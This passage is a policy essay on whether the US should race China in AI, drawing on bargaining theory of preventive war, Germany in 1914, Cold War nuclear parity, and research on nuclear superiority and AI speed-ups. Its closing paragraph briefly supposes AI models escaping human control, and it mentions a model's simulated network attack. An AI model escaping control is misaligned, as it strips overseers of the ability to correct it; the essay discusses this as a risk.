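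### What Beijing has done so far

Evidence about Beijing is mostly indirect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Chinese policy debates are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from public statements and successive rule changes.

China has reacted most clearly to American restrictions, which prompted its crash programme to make advanced chips. A comparable reaction to American acceleration is harder to find, perhaps partly because China is short of chips and money. In that case, China could react much more strongly if its chipmakers succeed.

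It is not yet clear from the 2026 calls for pacing whether China would slow down too. Chinese officials attacked Amodei's proposal to hold China back, but that reveals little about how they would respond to an offer of equal limits. American companies have not slowed down enough to test this either. Anthropic delayed one training run, but too briefly to show how Chinese companies would respond to a year-long slowdown.

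## Whether parity is the danger point

A rival that catches up is a threat only if catching up lets it do something new, or makes it willing to take risks it used to avoid. People who argue for speeding up usually assume that one of these is true without saying what would change.

### Why a leader might fight before the rival catches up

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that both prefer. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to keep its demands modest, but nobody can enforce the promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

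Neither side has to be aggressive or misinformed for this to happen. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects to be attacked later. Nitze described this kind of fear when he later explained the 1954 date, saying that Soviet bombs would weaken the American nuclear threat even if Moscow never used them.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Suppose two states, a leader and a rival, are dividing territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, leaving 80 for the winner. The rival has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 percent chance from next year on. If the leader fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 80, or 56 a year. If it waits, the rival can expect 60 percent of 80, or 48 a year,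 from a war and will accept nothing less, so the leader keeps at most 52.

A permanent settlement that gave the rival 35 and the leader 65 would be better for both than fighting now. But the rival would demand more next year, and both sides know it. The most it can do is give up everything this year, while it is still weak. The leader would then be 44 better off than if it had fought, but would lose 4 in every later year, which would use up the gain after 11 years. A leader that cares enough about the long run will fight if:

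**rise in the rival's chance of winning × share that survives a war > share that a war destroys**

If a war destroys a fifth, the rise has to be more than 25 percentage points.

| Rival's chance of winning, now and next year | Leader's yearly share if it fights now | Most it can keep later by waiting | Better choice for a patient leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 60% | 56 | 52 | Fight |
| 30%, then 50% | 56 | 60 | Wait |
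| 10%, then 40% | 72 | 68 | Fight |
| 45%, then 55% | 44 | 56 | Wait |

This calculation depends on the size and speed of the shift in power, not on whether the rival reaches parity. In the third row, the leader has a reason to attack even though the rival is still weaker after its rise. In the last row, the rival overtakes the leader and there is no reason to fight. A slower rise is safer because the rival spends longer in a weak position, where it has to make concessions.

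The model also gives acceleration some support. If speeding up would hold the rival's rise below 25 points, the leader could avoid a war it would otherwise want. But if the leader pulls ahead very quickly, the rival has a reason to fight before it falls too far behind.

### Germany and the Russian army in 1914

German leaders before the First World War thought they faced a shift like this. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways to carry it west, and the Germans expected the programme to be complete by about 1917.

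Germany first tried to speed up its own military build-up. According to Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), the General Staff found Russia's progress particularly threatening by 1910, and laws passed in 1912 and 1913 made the German army much larger. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that Germany could have afforded to do more, since it was spending only about 3.5 percent of national income on defence, but that its political system could not raise the money. By 1914 Germany's leaders believed they were losing the arms race.

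That year Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told the foreign secretary that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. He saw no alternative to a preventive war. According to *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, Kaiser Wilhelm II put the idea to a banker on 21 June, and it later reached the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as well as diplomats and a newspaper editor. Bethmann said in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

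Historians disagree about how much this belief mattered, and *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out several of their positions. Marc Trachtenberg accepts that preventive thinking shaped German policy, but finds similar thinking in France and Russia. Dale Copeland replies that the French and Russians would have preferred peace and mobilised only because they thought a German attack was days away. Stephen Schuker doubts that the danger was real, because German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking about preventive war. Otte thinks Bethmann was trying to confine the fighting to Austria and Serbia.

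Fearon takes the middle position that German leaders hoped Russia would back down but were more willing to risk war because they feared its future strength. Earlier events support this view. German chiefs of staff had asked for preventive wars in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and civilian leaders had refused each time. Fear of decline was evidently not enough by itself to start a war, and in 1914 there was also a crisis in the Balkans.

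The commitment problem also does not explain why Russia was willing to fight, since a rising state should want to wait. All the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, and Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, takes this paradox as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory.

### What changed when the Soviets reached nuclear parity

A nuclear war could destroy far more than a fifth of what the two sides were fighting over. Under Powell's condition, if a war would destroy more than half, even a shift from the rival's certain defeat to its certain victory would not make fighting worthwhile. This holds only if the leader cannot destroy the rival's weapons in a first strike. The rival therefore becomes much safer once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and it may reach that point with far fewer weapons than the leader has.

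Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many bombs, but no president ordered an attack. The most dangerous crises of the Cold War, over Berlin and Cuba, also came well before parity. In mid-1962, a few months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets had only 38 intercontinental missiles on launchers. This weakness was probably one reason they put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of the United States. A rival that is far behind can be dangerous because it is trying to catch up.

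By 1971 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, but neither country attacked the other. They had begun the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969, and in May 1972 they signed two agreements. One limited each side to two sites for defending against missiles. The other was a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The Soviets kept more launchers, while the Americans kept more warheads and long-range bombers.

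Parity probably made these agreements easier. In 1946 the Soviets would have had to give up building a bomb that the Americans already had, but in 1972 they could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. Parity was not the only cause, though. By then satellites let each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors, and President Lyndon Johnson had proposed talks in 1967, before the Soviets had caught up.

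The competition continued. The 1972 agreements did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites studies finding that nuclear states have kept trying to make their rivals' weapons easier to destroy, although in theory neither side should gain much from an advantage once both can retaliate.

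The Soviet Union also intervened in Angola and Ethiopia in the 1970s and invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and some Americans blamed the loss of US superiority. They may have been right, but this is hard to show because the Soviet Union had sent troops into Hungary in 1956, when it was much further behind.

### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

If a larger arsenal helps a country get its way, the leading country loses that advantage at parity, even without a war. Two studies published in the same journal in 2013 reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a larger arsenal does help.

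In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one gives way. He argues that superiority makes a state more willing to run that risk. To test this, he collected 52 dyads, or pairs of opposing states, from crises between nuclear powers. He used a probit regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and controlled for differences in conventional strength, the ability to retaliate and what was at stake. States with nuclear superiority were more likely to win. His later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that they were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

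Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 "compellent" threats made between 1918 and 2001. These are military threats that demand a change in the status quo, such as giving up territory, whereas deterrent threats try to prevent a change. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and using them as punishment would seriously harm the user's own interests. In a 2019 roundtable, Trager, Beardsley and colleagues highlight a stronger finding from Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, that nuclear-armed states did worse at coercion than states without nuclear weapons.

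Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. Kroenig compared nuclear states that had larger arsenals with those that had smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not. A country that successfully resists a demand may also count as winning a crisis, even though it has not compelled anyone.

Kroenig's comparison is closer to the question of parity, but his result is fragile. Several of his 52 pairs can come from one crisis, so they are not independent tests. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. The reanalysis gave more weight to whether a state had an assured ability to retaliate. If that is right, the rival gains most when it acquires that ability, and reaching parity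 afterwards adds little.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's larger sample has a different weakness. Many of the threats in it had little to do with nuclear weapons, and the Stimson Center says any conclusion about the nuclear balance depends on a few cases in which leaders took serious risks.

Both studies may also be looking at an unusual set of disputes, because a state that expects to lose can give way before a crisis begins. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that the states that do enter crises are therefore well matched, and that nobody can predict from their arsenals which will win. Superiority could then be useful without showing up in the results, because it had its effect before the crisis. This makes Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding weaker evidence that superiority is useless, but it doesn't fix the problems with Kroenig's finding.

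### Whether a short AI lead could be decisive

A lead of a few months would not ordinarily give a country much power over a rival, but it could if AI greatly sped up its own improvement. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its models start to make AI research ten times as fast. Before China reached the same point, American companies would make progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If that progress allowed the United States to disable China's weapons or shut down its AI projects, China might never catch up.

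On this view a parity date is extremely urgent, because arriving six months late could mean losing permanently. That depends on the size of the speed-up. If research only doubled in speed, a little more than METR found at Anthropic, six months would yield a year of progress, and it is much harder to see how that would be decisive.

The trailing country would also have reason to worry. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence and identifies a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Here the leader is the rising power. It could promise not to use superintelligence against its rival, but the rival could not enforce that promise once the leader had it. A belief that a short lead will be decisive therefore gives the leader a reason to hurry and the rival a reason to attack.

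Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find better ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, that where safety is critical, the use of a technology lags its invention by decades.

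If they are right, the date when Chinese models match American ones is a much weaker indicator of power. Suppose the American army needs five years to reorganise around a useful new model. If the Chinese army gets an equivalent model six months later but needs only four years, it will be ready first. The United States would gain more by adopting the technology a year sooner than by developing it six months sooner.

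Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence about self-improvement. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence against a large speed-up, since models can do much of the work while humans choose the questions. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

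The argument about organisations is strongest for hospitals, armies and whole economies. It is weaker for an AI company, which can put a new model to work on its own research almost immediately. That company's research could advance quickly while little changed outside the laboratory. But the company would probably need sensors, weapons and a military willing to use them to disarm a nuclear power, and these all take time to build and test. The dispute is therefore largely about whether software alone could do something decisive. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle think it could, but nobody has yet shown how.

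### Capabilities that are dangerous whoever leads

Cyberattack capability is the clearest example of a threshold that matters regardless of who leads. Kimi K3 was months behind the best American models when it completed its attack on a simulated company network. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people outside the Chinese government could also use them for attacks.

Slow organisations make this danger worse. An attacker can use a new model at once, while hospitals and water companies may take a long time to repair their systems. Suppose American models can find a class of serious software flaws seven months before freely available ones can, and most organisations need a year to install the fixes. Those organisations will be exposed for five months. A longer lead would help if American companies shared what they found and defenders used the time. Making the best American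 model more capable would help only if it also made the repairs faster. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want much more effort put into making society resilient.

Likewise, a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be equally dangerous whether it ranked first or tenth.

The danger of losing control of an AI system is different. If models become able to escape human control at some level of capability, as Amodei fears a swarm of agents might, the company with the most advanced models will probably reach that level first. Speeding up means reaching it sooner, and a forecast of when China will catch up does not help predict when that will happen.
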